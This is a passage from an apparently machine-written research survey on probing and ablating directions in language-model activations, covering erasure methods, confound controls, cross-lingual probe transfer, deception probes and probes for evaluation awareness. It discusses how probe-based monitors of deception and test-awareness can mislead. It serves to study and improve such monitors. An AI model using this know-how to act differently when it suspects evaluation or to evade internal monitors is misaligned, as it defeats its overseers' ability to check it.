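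INLP needs many rounds because a classifier's weights usually don't point along δ, so each projection removes only part of the difference between the averages. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with one projection along the difference between the averages, in an experiment on gender in word vectors. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the other relations between words less.

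The choice of removal method can change the conclusion about where a model uses parts of speech. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, whose activations have 768 coordinates. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still identify parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, which is enough for 18 classes. INLP damaged the model's predictions most when applied at layer 6, and LEACE when applied at layer 11.

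They also erased part-of-speech information from every layer of larger models. Because a change at one layer alters the activations at all later ones, they fitted each layer's eraser only after applying the earlier ones. In LLaMA-7B, the prediction loss was 0.69 bits per byte, and erasing random directions left it at that level. LEACE raised it to 1.73, and an older method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised it to 3.24. Guessing tokens from their frequency alone gives 2.90, so the older method made the model predict worse than if it had ignored the context, and much of that damage can't be due to the loss of part-of-speech information.

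### A new probe can recover what ablation seemed to remove

Many researchers skip erasure and ablate only the direction that the probe found. If the model then performs worse, they conclude that its performance depended on the information, and if nothing changes, they conclude that it didn't. Both conclusions assume that the ablation removed the information, and Jiang (2026) tested that assumption in *Refit the Probe*.

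The study used three tasks with known intermediate states. In Parity, a model reads a string of zeros and ones and tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd. In Dyck, it tracks how deeply brackets are nested. In S₃, it tracks the order of three objects through a series of rearrangements. Jiang trained four-layer models of five architectures on each task, with four random seeds each, and later fine-tuned two small pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M.

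After ablating each probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. Accuracy stayed at 100% for a transformer on Dyck and went from 98.7% to 98.8% for a Mamba model on Parity. In 58 of 60 runs on the small models, the new probe's accuracy was within two percentage points of the original's. Ablating all the directions of a probe with several classes made no difference either.

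Suppose an activation stores a label y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Ablating that coordinate gives (0, y), which the old probe can't read but a new one can. The model's performance collapses if it also reads the first coordinate, and doesn't change if it reads the second. Neither outcome shows whether the model needs y, because the activation still contains y in both cases.

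A trained probe can give one of the copies very little weight. If the second copy has independent noise with five times the standard deviation of the first's, the best linear classifier gives it one twenty-fifth as much weight. But the difference of means weights both copies equally, so it points along (1, 1), and removing that direction leaves no linear trace of y. By the theorem behind LEACE, removing the difference-of-means direction has this effect for any label with two values, at least on the data used to compute the averages. Jiang's result therefore applies to classifiers' weight vectors and doesn't automatically extend to difference-of-means directions.

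Jiang then replaced single-direction ablation with INLP, which erases a whole subspace, and measured the share of above-chance accuracy that was lost. On Parity and S₃, removing single directions had lowered the small models' accuracy by between 0% and 4.9%. INLP removed between 0.78 and 0.98 of above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while erasing random subspaces of the same dimension removed at most 0.04. On Parity, the pretrained models lost 0.71 (Pythia) and 0.89 (Mamba) with INLP, and less than 0.03 with random subspaces. A loss of 0.71 would reduce a perfect model's accuracy to 64.5%, where guessing gives 50%.

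These results contradict the earlier impression that the models didn't need the information, but the size of the effect is less certain. Only 4 of the 16 erasures in the pretrained models reduced a new probe to chance before Jiang's limit of 256 directions, so Jiang treats the losses as lower bounds. But 256 directions are a third of these models' width, and INLP may have removed other things the models needed, which would overstate the losses. A random subspace doesn't fully control for this, since it is less likely to contain anything useful. Parity has only two classes, so LEACE could test the same claim by removing a single direction.

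In one of the small Mamba runs, a new Parity probe reached only 51.4% accuracy after INLP had removed 23 directions, but the model still solved the task well. The label may have survived in a nonlinear form that no linear probe could detect.

Jiang also found technical reasons why an ablation might seem to have no effect. Researchers often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before training a probe, then convert the weights back afterwards. Suppose two coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 and receive equal weights. After conversion, the weights are in the ratio 1 to 100, so the probe's direction lies almost entirely along the coordinate that barely varies, and ablating that direction hardly changes the activations. In the pretrained Mamba, the Parity direction carried no more variance than a random one, and ablating it reduced performance by only 0.02%.

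The effect of an ablation also depends on the layer, and a strong probe result at one layer is a poor guide to where an ablation will have an effect. Several layers often tie for the best probe accuracy on Dyck, and a small Mamba model lost 12% to 14% from an ablation at one such layer and nothing at the next. In the pretrained Pythia, a Dyck probe was most accurate at layer 11, but ablation did the most damage at layer 7.

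### A second copy of the suspect feature

Jiang wanted to know whether a model needs the information that a probe targets. The same check is useful when the removed direction belongs to a suspected artefact. Suppose the activations in the example with English and French statements encode language in two coordinates and truth in a third, so that a true English statement is at (10, 10, 1). On the skewed sample, the difference of means for truth is (16, 16, 2). The researcher trains a language classifier that happens to rely on the first coordinate and removes that direction.

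Her truth probe is now (0, 16, 2). It gives every statement the same score as the original probe did in the two-axis example, so it is still right 90% of the time on the skewed sample and 50% on a balanced one. She might report that her finding held after she removed language, even though it still depends entirely on language.

To catch this, she should train a new classifier for the suspect feature after the removal. In her case, it would identify the language every time. The fact that her truth result survived the removal counts against language as an explanation only if the new classifier fails.

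The classifier must be tested on new texts, because LEACE guarantees that a linear classifier will fail on the texts used to fit it. The classifier should also be at least as flexible as the method being tested. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to representations of face photographs from four vision models, removing attributes such as smiling one at a time. A linear classifier tested on the fitting data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. On new photographs, linear classifiers reached 0.54 to 0.55 on average, and small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. The removal was nearly complete for a linear probe, but a nonlinear method could still have used the attribute.

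### Removing part of the real signal

Removal can also make a sound finding look like an artefact. In the original two-axis example, subtracting axis 1 removed language and left truth untouched because the researcher knew which axis was language. Usually she has to estimate the language direction, for example by subtracting the average French activation from the average English one. In the skewed sample, 90% of English statements are true and 90% of French ones are false, so the averages are (10, 0.8) and (−10, −0.8). Their difference, (20, 1.6), lies partly along the truth axis, so removing that direction also removes some of the truth signal.

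Suppose her probe uses only the truth axis, and that random noise along this axis has a standard deviation of 1. The probe's AUROC is 0.92. She then orthogonalises the probe against the estimated language direction.

| Pair to be compared | Share of pairs | Average gap before | Average gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True English and false French | 81% | 2 | 0.4 |
| True and false in the same language | 18% | 2 | 2 |
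| True French and false English | 1% | 2 | 3.6 |
| AUROC over all pairs | | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The AUROC falls to 0.67 even though the probe never used language. The most common pairs lose most of their separation because the correction lowers the scores of English statements, which are true more often. A researcher could easily mistake this fall for evidence that most of the original result was an artefact.

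He, Li and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when a label and an unwanted feature are correlated. If a linear score still carries information about the label, it cannot both have the same average for each value of the feature and ignore the feature among examples with the same label. For example, if English statements are true more often, a perfect truth score should average higher on English text, and forcing the averages to be equal distorts it.

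The main experiment used chest X-rays. The label was a collapsed lung, and the unwanted feature was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat that condition. A collapsed lung was visible in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. After LEACE removed the tube feature, the AUROC of linear probes for a collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Part of this fall is legitimate, since a probe can use the tube as a shortcut. But among patients without a tube, where the shortcut can't help, the AUROC still fell from 0.886 to 0.808.

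Removing the direction deleted some of the real signal and left some of the unwanted signal from the tube. A classifier given the diagnosis could still distinguish X-rays that showed a tube from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.771 within diagnostic groups.

An analyst can fix this by estimating the unwanted direction separately within each class of the label. In the two-axis example, this means subtracting French from English among the true statements, and again among the false ones. Both differences are (20, 0), which has no truth component. For the X-rays, removing the within-class directions left the linear probes with an AUROC of 0.865, and the tube was about as hard to detect within diagnostic groups as before. This method needs enough examples of every combination, including rare ones like an X-ray with a tube and no collapsed lung. An analyst who can choose the texts could instead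 estimate the language direction from a separate, balanced set.

### What to compare the removal with

Deleting any direction may change a result a little, so a removal needs a control, usually a random direction of the same length. If ablating the random direction leaves the result intact, ablation in general doesn't explain the effect of removing the dominant one. But this control is weak, because removing a dominant direction could do more damage merely by changing the activations more. In a model with 5,120 coordinates, a random direction carries on average 1/5,120 of the variance, or about 0.02%, while a dominant direction may carry a large share.

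Researchers can correct for this by comparing the probe direction with random directions of similar variance. Jiang used random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. Removing any of them lowered the model's relative accuracy by no more than 0.4%, so variance alone doesn't explain the damage from removing Jiang's probe directions.

If an experiment removes several directions, its control should remove the same number. On Dyck, removing random 100-dimensional subspaces reduced the small models' relative accuracy by between 31% and 64%, whereas removing 32 random dimensions reduced it by less than 4% for most of them. In the BERT experiment, the random control removed only 18 dimensions. That is a suitable comparison for LEACE, which removed 17, but a weak one for INLP, which removed 360.

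With thousands of coordinates and a hundred examples, a probe can fit any labels perfectly. To test whether its score is due to chance, researchers shuffle the labels, repeat the whole analysis many times, and compare the real score with the shuffled ones. This test doesn't rule out confounds. Shuffling the truth labels also breaks their correlation with language, so a probe that detects only language will beat the shuffled scores as easily as one that detects truth. Researchers can address a known confound by shuffling labels only within groups that share it, for instance by shuffling the labels of English and French statements separately.

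*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a matched control can change the interpretation of a score. The paper tests whether the J-lens captures who did what to whom. "The doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor" contain the same concepts, so a monitor that lists only concepts can't tell them apart. The researchers defined the J-space part of an activation as its best reconstruction from at most 16 J-lens vectors with non-negative weights. They then trained linear probes to predict whether a person in the sentence performed or received the action.

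| Source of the probe's input | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Activation without its J-space part | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace of the same dimension | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

A random slice of the activation scores slightly higher than the J-space part. Without that control, the J-space scores would look like weak evidence that the lens captures roles, because they are above the 50% expected by chance. Removing the J-space part barely lowers the score, which suggests that most of the role information lies elsewhere.

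The comparison is imperfect because the J-space part uses different vectors for each sentence, while the random subspace stays the same, which may make it easier to decode with a linear probe. The high scores for the full activation also depend on the test sentences mentioning pairs of people that appeared in training. When the researchers trained the probes on some pairs and tested them on another, accuracy at the same position fell to 28.3%, well below chance, so the probes hadn't found a general representation of roles there.

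The researchers ablated the ten most active J-lens directions while the models ran. To isolate the effect on roles (who did what), they measured the proportional loss on questions about roles and subtracted the proportional loss on questions about which concepts were present. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the difference was 0.275, compared with 0.006 for a random subspace, and accuracy on roles fell from 99% to 74%. In Qwen, the difference was a negligible 0.014. In Gemma-3-12B, ablation at the same position reduced accuracy on roles from 88% to 74%, but the comparison isn't valid for that model because it requires the two kinds of question to be equally difficult, and they weren't.

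A method that detects an effect in one model may still miss one in another. Dawlah and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from the positive result that their design detects an effect where there is one, and that the other models' null results are genuine. The result for Gemma-3-12B is also inconclusive rather than null.

They also tried adding a role direction to the activations instead of removing one. Their most informative control was adding the role direction of a person who didn't appear in the sentence. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, this changed the measure of role assignment about as much as adding the correct person's direction did, across a fourfold range of strengths, so the effect evidently wasn't specific to the correct person. However, a separate check of the editing method, which swapped one person's J-lens vector for another's, had almost no effect in any of the three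 models. The edits may have been too weak to change role assignments at all.

### When a removal works through an unused direction

Removing a direction can have almost no effect even when the network normally uses it, because other parts of the network can take over. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues in which normally inactive components compensated when an intervention disabled another component. The paper itself describes the opposite error, in which an intervention has an effect for the wrong reason.

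The error arises in subspace patching, which replaces an activation's projection on u with the projection from another input. Suppose the first coordinate records a feature as +1 or −1, but no later layer reads it. The second coordinate strongly affects the output but is always 0 in practice. The model really uses the feature through some other path. A researcher now patches the direction u = (1, 1)/√2, taking the projection from an input at (1, 0) and inserting it into one at (−1, 0). The new activation is

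(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second coordinate has become active, and the output changes as if the feature had changed. Yet the model normally uses neither coordinate when it uses the feature. Patching either one alone would have no effect, because nothing downstream uses the first and the second is 0 in both inputs.

Ablation can also mislead, because removing a direction can change a model's behaviour even if the model wasn't using that direction beforehand. For example, removing u from (−1, 0) gives (−0.5, 0.5), and removing it from (1, 0) gives (0.5, −0.5). In both cases, the ablation gives a nonzero value to a coordinate that is normally zero. One way to check whether the model was using u is to split it into the part that later layers read and the part they don't, and intervene on each separately.

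*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes this account. Deciding what counts as an illusion is difficult because models commonly spread one feature over many coordinates, so a direction that works only as a whole isn't suspicious in itself. The direction in the example is suspicious because the second coordinate never varies on ordinary inputs. A researcher can look for this by comparing the activations after an intervention with their natural range.

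### When the direction is the finding

In the cases so far, the suspect direction cast doubt on a claim about something else. When the claim is about the direction itself, for example that it controls a behaviour, a change in that behaviour after ablation supports the claim. The best-known example is earlier research that found a single direction mediates refusal in chat models.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction behind capitulation, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They put 568 factual questions to eight models and challenged the answers in several ways. For each question on which a model sometimes gave way and sometimes didn't, they took the difference between its average activations in the two cases, which cancels whatever is specific to the question. They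 required an AUROC of at least 0.70 on held-out questions, and one clearly higher than the scores obtained after shuffling the labels within each question.

Three models passed the test, all with at least 7 billion parameters. The direction in Qwen2.5-7B scored highest, at 0.778. Ablating it at every layer reduced the rate at which the model switched to a wrong answer by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3), about a quarter of the original rate. Llama-3.1-8B's direction barely passed, at 0.710, and ablating it changed the rate by +1.4 points (−2.0 to +4.8). Ablating a direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B that had failed the test changed the rate by −2.1 points (−5.9 to +2.1).

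Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's accuracy predicts whether its direction matters causally. This is plausible, but they tested only three models, and the intervals are wide. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so the smaller model may have responded just as strongly. The contrast with Llama is clearer, but the three models differ in more than their probes' accuracy. Llama's result is the useful one for the artefact question because it shows that a direction can outperform its permuted-label baseline on unseen questions and still have no detectable effect on behaviour.

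Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, found a larger effect in Llama-3.3-70B. The study used 100 requests that mildly conflict with a model's values, such as one to draft a message with an unkind premise. Llama responded to 42 with a clarifying question instead of an answer. Jalal-Kamali used half the requests to compute the difference in mean activations, just before the model began to write, between those that led to a clarifying question and those that didn't. He tested this direction on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

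| Clarifying questions per 50 requests | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 21 | 23 |
| Fitted direction ablated at all 80 layers | 9 | 5 |
| Random direction ablated at all 80 layers | 19 | 23 |

The random ablation changed the wording of most responses, so it wasn't too weak to have an effect. Directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, which makes a chance fit unlikely. Adding the direction also changed the share of clarifying questions, which ranged from 0% to 86% depending on the strength and sign used.

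The experiment doesn't include a refit check, which would help explain the 9 and 5 clarifying questions that remained. Jalal-Kamali computed the direction at layer 40, and the groups may differ along another direction at other layers. The remaining questions could come from that other direction or from a process that involves neither direction.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on a 1-billion-parameter Llama that had played no part in producing the responses. The probe still predicted which requests the larger model would question, with a balanced accuracy of 72%, compared with 87% for a probe on the larger model's own activations. The requests that the larger model questions must therefore differ from the others, probably in how ambiguous they are. The ablated direction might represent the ambiguity of a request, which leads the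 model to ask, or the decision to ask. Ablating either would reduce clarifying questions. Asking the ablated model directly whether a request is ambiguous could help distinguish these possibilities, because it should still recognise ambiguity if only the decision to ask is gone.

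## How should prompts and baselines be chosen to expose a dominant direction?

Removing a direction works only as well as the researcher's estimate of it. If she can choose the prompts, she can often avoid needing that estimate by choosing them so that the suspect feature can't predict the label. She also needs a baseline, such as the score of a direction with no relevant content on the same prompts, because a score means little without one.

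### Crossing the label with the suspect features

In a crossed design, every value of the label occurs with every combination of the other features that might explain the result. A study of truth could use true and false statements, in English and French, as plain sentences and as quiz questions, about geography and chemistry, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 groups. If each group has the same number of prompts, knowing a prompt's language, format and topic doesn't help to predict whether it is true.

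In the example with English at +10 and French at −10, the average true statement is now at (0, 1) and the average false one at (0, −1). The difference of means is (0, 2), which has no language component, and the researcher did not need to identify the language axis to get this result.

A crossed design balances only the features the researcher thought of. In Devbunova's study, which crossed format with purpose, a probe could still have recognised where the prompts came from. One remedy is to reuse the same text in every group, for example by placing different instructions around an identical task, so that most of the overlooked features stay constant. Balancing also can't separate two features whose directions overlap.

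Researchers should report results for each group separately, because a probe that detects only language can score 50% on balanced English statements by getting all the true ones right and all the false ones wrong.

### What a failed transfer can mean

A harder test is to leave a whole group, such as a language, out of training. If a probe trained on English also works in Arabic, it probably doesn't depend on anything specific to English. If it fails in Arabic, the activations may still contain the concept in a form that the English probe can't detect.

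*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a readout that uses only the first of three coordinates. True English claims lie at (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0), and false ones at (−2, 1, 0) and (−2, −1, 0), so a threshold of zero separates them. True Arabic claims lie at (4, 7, 0) and (6, 7, 0), and false ones at (4, 3, 0) and (6, 3, 0). The readout gives true and false Arabic claims the same scores, 4 and 6, although the second coordinate separates them perfectly.

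Now suppose Arabic merely adds 5 to the first coordinate, so true claims score 7 and false ones score 3. The readout classifies everything as true, but it still ranks every true claim above every false one, because the shift adds the same number to every Arabic score.

| Noise-free results in Arabic | Accuracy of the English probe | AUROC of the English probe | AUROC of a new Arabic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
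| Shifted activations | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Truth on a different axis | 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| No linear trace of truth | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, so the researcher also has to compute the AUROC on just the Arabic claims. If she pools the shifted Arabic claims with the English ones, false Arabic claims (score 3) outrank true English ones (score 2), and the AUROC drops to 0.75.

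A probe's confidence is no better a guide than its accuracy. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) applies an English safety probe to other languages and treats reduced confidence as a sign that a language has its own separate representation. But a logistic probe that gives an unsafe prompt a score of 3 is 95% confident, and shifting every score by −2 reduces this to 73% without changing how the prompts rank. Centring the activations prevents this only if the researcher subtracts each language's own average and the languages have the same mix of safe and unsafe prompts.

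Something like the rotated case seems to occur in real models. Ahmad and colleagues asked eight models to judge 1,500 claims in eight languages. Llama-3B's verdicts on the Arabic claims had an AUROC of 0.523, hardly better than guessing, but a linear probe on its activations reached 0.871. They then used translated pairs of claims to fit a shift and rotation from Arabic activations to English ones. Applying this transformation at up to three layers raised the AUROC of the model's own verdicts to 0.841.

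The best control scrambled which claim went with which translation. On average across all models and the seven other languages, the correct pairing raised the AUROC from 0.820 to 0.853, and the scrambled pairing lowered it to 0.621. The improvement therefore depends on matching the content of the claims. The false claims replace the right name or object with a wrong one, so the models may partly represent how familiar a combination is.

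### Training in one language and testing in others

Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained a linear probe on French questions to predict whether a model had answered correctly, then tested it on translations of the same question set. They also trained a probe in each test language to measure how much of any drop in performance is due to the transfer. The results below are for Qwen3 8B on open-ended factual questions, at the last token of the answer. The calibration error is the average gap between the probe's confidence and the share of answers that were correct.

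| Test language | AUROC, French probe | AUROC, probe trained in the test language | Calibration error, French probe | Calibration error, probe trained in the test language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

In Spanish, the French probe ranks answers almost as well as a Spanish one, but its calibration error is nearly twice as large. A shift in the scores would explain the larger error. Kyriakou and colleagues suggest that calibration suffers when the model's accuracy differs between languages, but that can't explain the Spanish result, because Qwen answered 18% of these questions correctly in both French and Spanish. In English and Polish, the ranking also gets worse, so a shift in the scores can't be the only problem there.

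Some of the transferable signal may concern the question rather than the answer. At the last token of the prompt, before Qwen had written anything, the French probe reached 0.73 in French and 0.71 in Spanish. A probe that had learned which kinds of question are hard would transfer well, because hard questions stay hard when translated.

Even perfect transfer between languages does little to rule out features that accompany the label in every language. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a deception probe on English prompts for Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested it in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The AUROC was 1.000 in every language, including when filler tokens made the honest prompts as long as the deceptive ones. But Nyoma's standard lie prompts ask the model to play a fiction game, while the honest ones are direct questions. Translation preserves that difference, so a probe that detected fiction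 would score equally well.

In a separate test, Nyoma trained probes on the fiction game and tested them on a bluffing game, and vice versa. The average AUROC within a model family was 0.873, so at least part of the signal carries over to another kind of lie. But both games ask the model to say something false, and the honest prompts don't. A crossed design would include honest answers within the fiction game. Steering gives another reason for suspicion, because adding the direction while the model answered eight questions never produced a coherent lie, and Nyoma describes the resulting text as resembling fiction.

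### Comparing directions from different groups

A researcher can also fit a direction in each group and compute the cosines between them. Noise alone lowers these cosines, so she needs a reference value, such as the cosine between directions from two halves of the same group. The claim in the title of *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) may not extend to languages with little training data. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), only the Belarusian direction was closely aligned with the English one. At layer 30, the Bashkir direction had a cosine of about −0.01 with the English one, but Bashkir's refusal signal peaked at around layers 35 to 40. A researcher should therefore check several layers, because a comparison at one layer can miss a signal that is present at another.

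Cosine has a further weakness, which is that it gives equal weight to coordinates that barely vary. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the activations have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second. The cosine is −0.8, as if the probes were nearly opposite, but their scores are almost identical. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this by weighting the cosine with the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

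cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B).

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores, which is 0.998 in the example. In Llama-3.3-70B, it explained 98% of the variance in how well truth probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. But the weighting is risky when a dominant direction is suspected. If both probes respond to language in the same way and the test set mixes languages, language dominates the covariance Σ and pushes the weighted cosine towards 1. Computing Σ within one language avoids that inflation.

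Researchers disagree about what follows when probes don't transfer between tasks. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers trained on different tasks to predict whether an answer is correct had little in common and failed to transfer. They concluded that the geometry of truth depends on the task. Ying and colleagues reply that the probes may have missed a shared direction. They found that probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user, but a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one.

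That reply doesn't establish a shared mechanism, because one probe can work on tasks that have nothing in common. If the model stores truth in coordinate 1 for one task and in coordinate 2 for another, the probe (1, 1) works on both. Training the probe on all tasks but one and testing it on the last would be more convincing. The steering results don't support a shared mechanism either, because the general direction slightly worsened the model's answers, while directions from single tasks made it more confident in correct ones.

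### Thirty-six framings of the same tasks

Researchers can also cross the wording of the prompts used to build a direction, but they rarely do. Studies of evaluation awareness usually use one phrasing to announce a test and one to suggest ordinary use. Noël wrote six of each and combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the task text identical in every framing. For each pair, Noël computed a difference-of-means direction in ten open models with up to 7 billion parameters, then scored the directions on the same 400 Situational Awareness prompts that Nguyen and colleagues had used. The score is the AUROC's distance from 0.5 at the layer where that distance is largest.

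Two directions built from the same pair of framings, but from separate halves of the tasks, had an average cosine of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs of framings had an average cosine of 0.37. A direction built from a single task had a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction built from all the tasks, so the choice of tasks hardly affected the direction.

Noël attributes 27% of the variance in the directions to a component common to all framings, 40% to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing. If these parts are perpendicular, two directions have a cosine of about 0.27 if they share neither framing, 0.6 if they share only the deployment framing and 0.7 if they share only the evaluation framing. A general representation of evaluation would have to lie in the common component, along with anything else the framings share.

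In Noël's tests of four Qwen2.5 models, the framing also determined whether larger models appeared more aware of being tested. The rows below all use the same evaluation framing, which describes a trial monitored by human supervisors, and differ only in the deployment framing.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
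| A service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Correlations over four models could easily be noise, so Noël split the scoring prompts in half and recalculated each trend. The trends from the two halves correlated at 0.78 across framings, or 0.87 after correcting for the smaller samples, so each framing reliably produces its own trend.

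### Why more framings help and more items don't

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, is a framework from psychology for measurements that depend on the experimenter's choices. It treats these choices as facets of the design and estimates how much of the variance in the scores each one accounts for. In Noël's main design, the facets are the framing and the sample of items. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance.

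The generalizability coefficient Eρ² measures how reliably a design ranks the models, from 0 (pure chance) to 1. For k framings and n blocks of items,

Eρ²(k, n) = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn)).

Here σ²_m is the variance between models, which the researcher wants to measure. σ²_mw measures how differently the models respond to the same framing, σ²_mi measures the same for items, and σ²_res is the remaining variance. The formula omits the effect of a framing that raises every model's score equally, because that effect doesn't change the ranking.

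With one framing and one sample of items, Noël obtained a coefficient of 0.018. With one framing and unlimited items, the last two terms vanish and the coefficient rises only to 0.021. If σ²_m is set to 1, σ²_mw is about 47, since 1/(1 + 47) is 0.021. Noël found σ²_mw to be 13.4 times as large as σ²_mi, so σ²_mi is about 3.5 on this scale. With unlimited framings and the study's four blocks of items, the coefficient would be about 1/(1 + 3.5/4), or 0.53, which agrees with Noël's 0.541 apart from rounding.

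Adding more items can't remove a distortion caused by the framing they all share. If that framing raises the 3B model's score and lowers the 7B model's, every additional item repeats the distortion. Different framings distort the scores differently, so averaging across them tends to cancel the distortions.

Even with unlimited framings, this design's reliability would stay below the conventional standard of 0.80. Noël estimates that about nine framings would be enough if the models really differed as much as the published scores do. Those scores span 0.102 across the four models, but the averages over all 36 framings span only 0.023.

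Implementation details also matter. Noël wrote 12 versions of the analysis that all fit the method's published description but differ in details such as which tokens the average excludes. When Noël added the choice of version as a facet, it accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other facet.

The main limitation is that these estimates come from four small models of one family, which may be about equally aware of being tested. If so, the models' share of the variance would be low however good the probe was. Noël repeated the analysis on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models, with up to 32 billion parameters. The correlation with model size was again positive for some framings and negative for others, though in OLMo-2 it was positive for 83% of them. The models' share of the variance was 2% to 3% in Qwen3 and 13% in OLMo-2, so the 0.8% figure doesn't hold across model families.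 The result also depends on the choice of framings, and other researchers might have written a less varied set.

### Two published claims about scale

Noël reanalysed two studies that had released enough data. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) applied Nguyen's method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that evaluation awareness grows with model size as a power law. Manek (2026) studied 11 models and reported that the depth of the best layer shifts with model size. Manek's scores fell as model size increased, but both published correlations lie within the range that Noël produced by changing the framing.

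Chaudhary's claim is the one that survives. Picking the best of many layers raises a score even when the direction carries no signal, and Noël estimated that this effect made up about 30% of a typical score in Chaudhary's study. Subtracting it lowered the correlation between score and model size only from 0.600 to 0.561. This is a fairly weak test, because Noël didn't run the 15 models with other framings or with directions built from shuffled labels. The trend could still depend on the single set of questions used to build the probe.

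Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Qwen models because the smaller ones seemed unusually aware of testing, possibly because test data had leaked into their training. In Noël's experiment, the small Qwen models outscored the large ones with only half of the framings. Contamination should raise their scores with every framing, so high scores from the small models don't establish contamination. Chaudhary and colleagues also tried three chat templates on GPT-OSS-20B, and the default one gave much higher peaks. They suggest that the other templates reduce the model's awareness, but the probe may instead be sensitive to formatting.

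Manek's claim about depth is less well supported. The AUROC is often nearly the same across many layers, so small changes in the data can change which layer scores highest. When Noël resampled the prompts, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the network, and in one case across 83%. The best layer's depth may shift with model size, but this method isn't precise enough to show it.

### Scores for directions without content

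Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to find out how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own capacity to learn. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the original probe's. Hewitt and Liang called this difference selectivity.

An evaluation-awareness direction comes from one set of prompts and receives its score on another, so it can't memorise the scoring labels. Noël therefore randomised the labels used to build it. Manek had released 204 questions, each with two versions that differ only in the answer letter. If a_i and b_i are the activations for the two versions, the real direction is the average of a_i − b_i. The control direction is

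d(s) = (1/n) Σ s_i(a_i − b_i),

where a coin toss sets each s_i to +1 or −1. Everything else stays the same, including the choice of the best layer.

These control directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. Manek's notebook contains two prompt formats and doesn't record which one produced the published results, so there were eight comparisons, two for each of the four models. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the published score is 0.211, and the control averages 0.148 with one format and 0.206 with the other. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score of 0.190 is below the control with both formats. No model's published score beat its control by two standard deviations with both formats. The percentages compare the scores of different directions, so a control at 70% doesn't mean that 70% of the original score is false.

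Choosing the best layer explains only part of the controls' success. The rest has to do with how different the testing and deployment prompts are. For a random direction, the expected squared gap between two classes, relative to the variance along that direction, is roughly

|δ|² / tr(Σ),

where δ is the difference between the class averages and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the activations. If the classes differed only along one direction of ordinary size, this ratio would be about one divided by the number of coordinates. Noël measured ratios 100 to 1,000 times larger. The difference between the two sets of prompts is therefore a dominant direction itself, and almost any other direction overlaps with it a little. The formula predicts an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, close to the 0.599 that Noël observed.

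### What a text-only classifier can show

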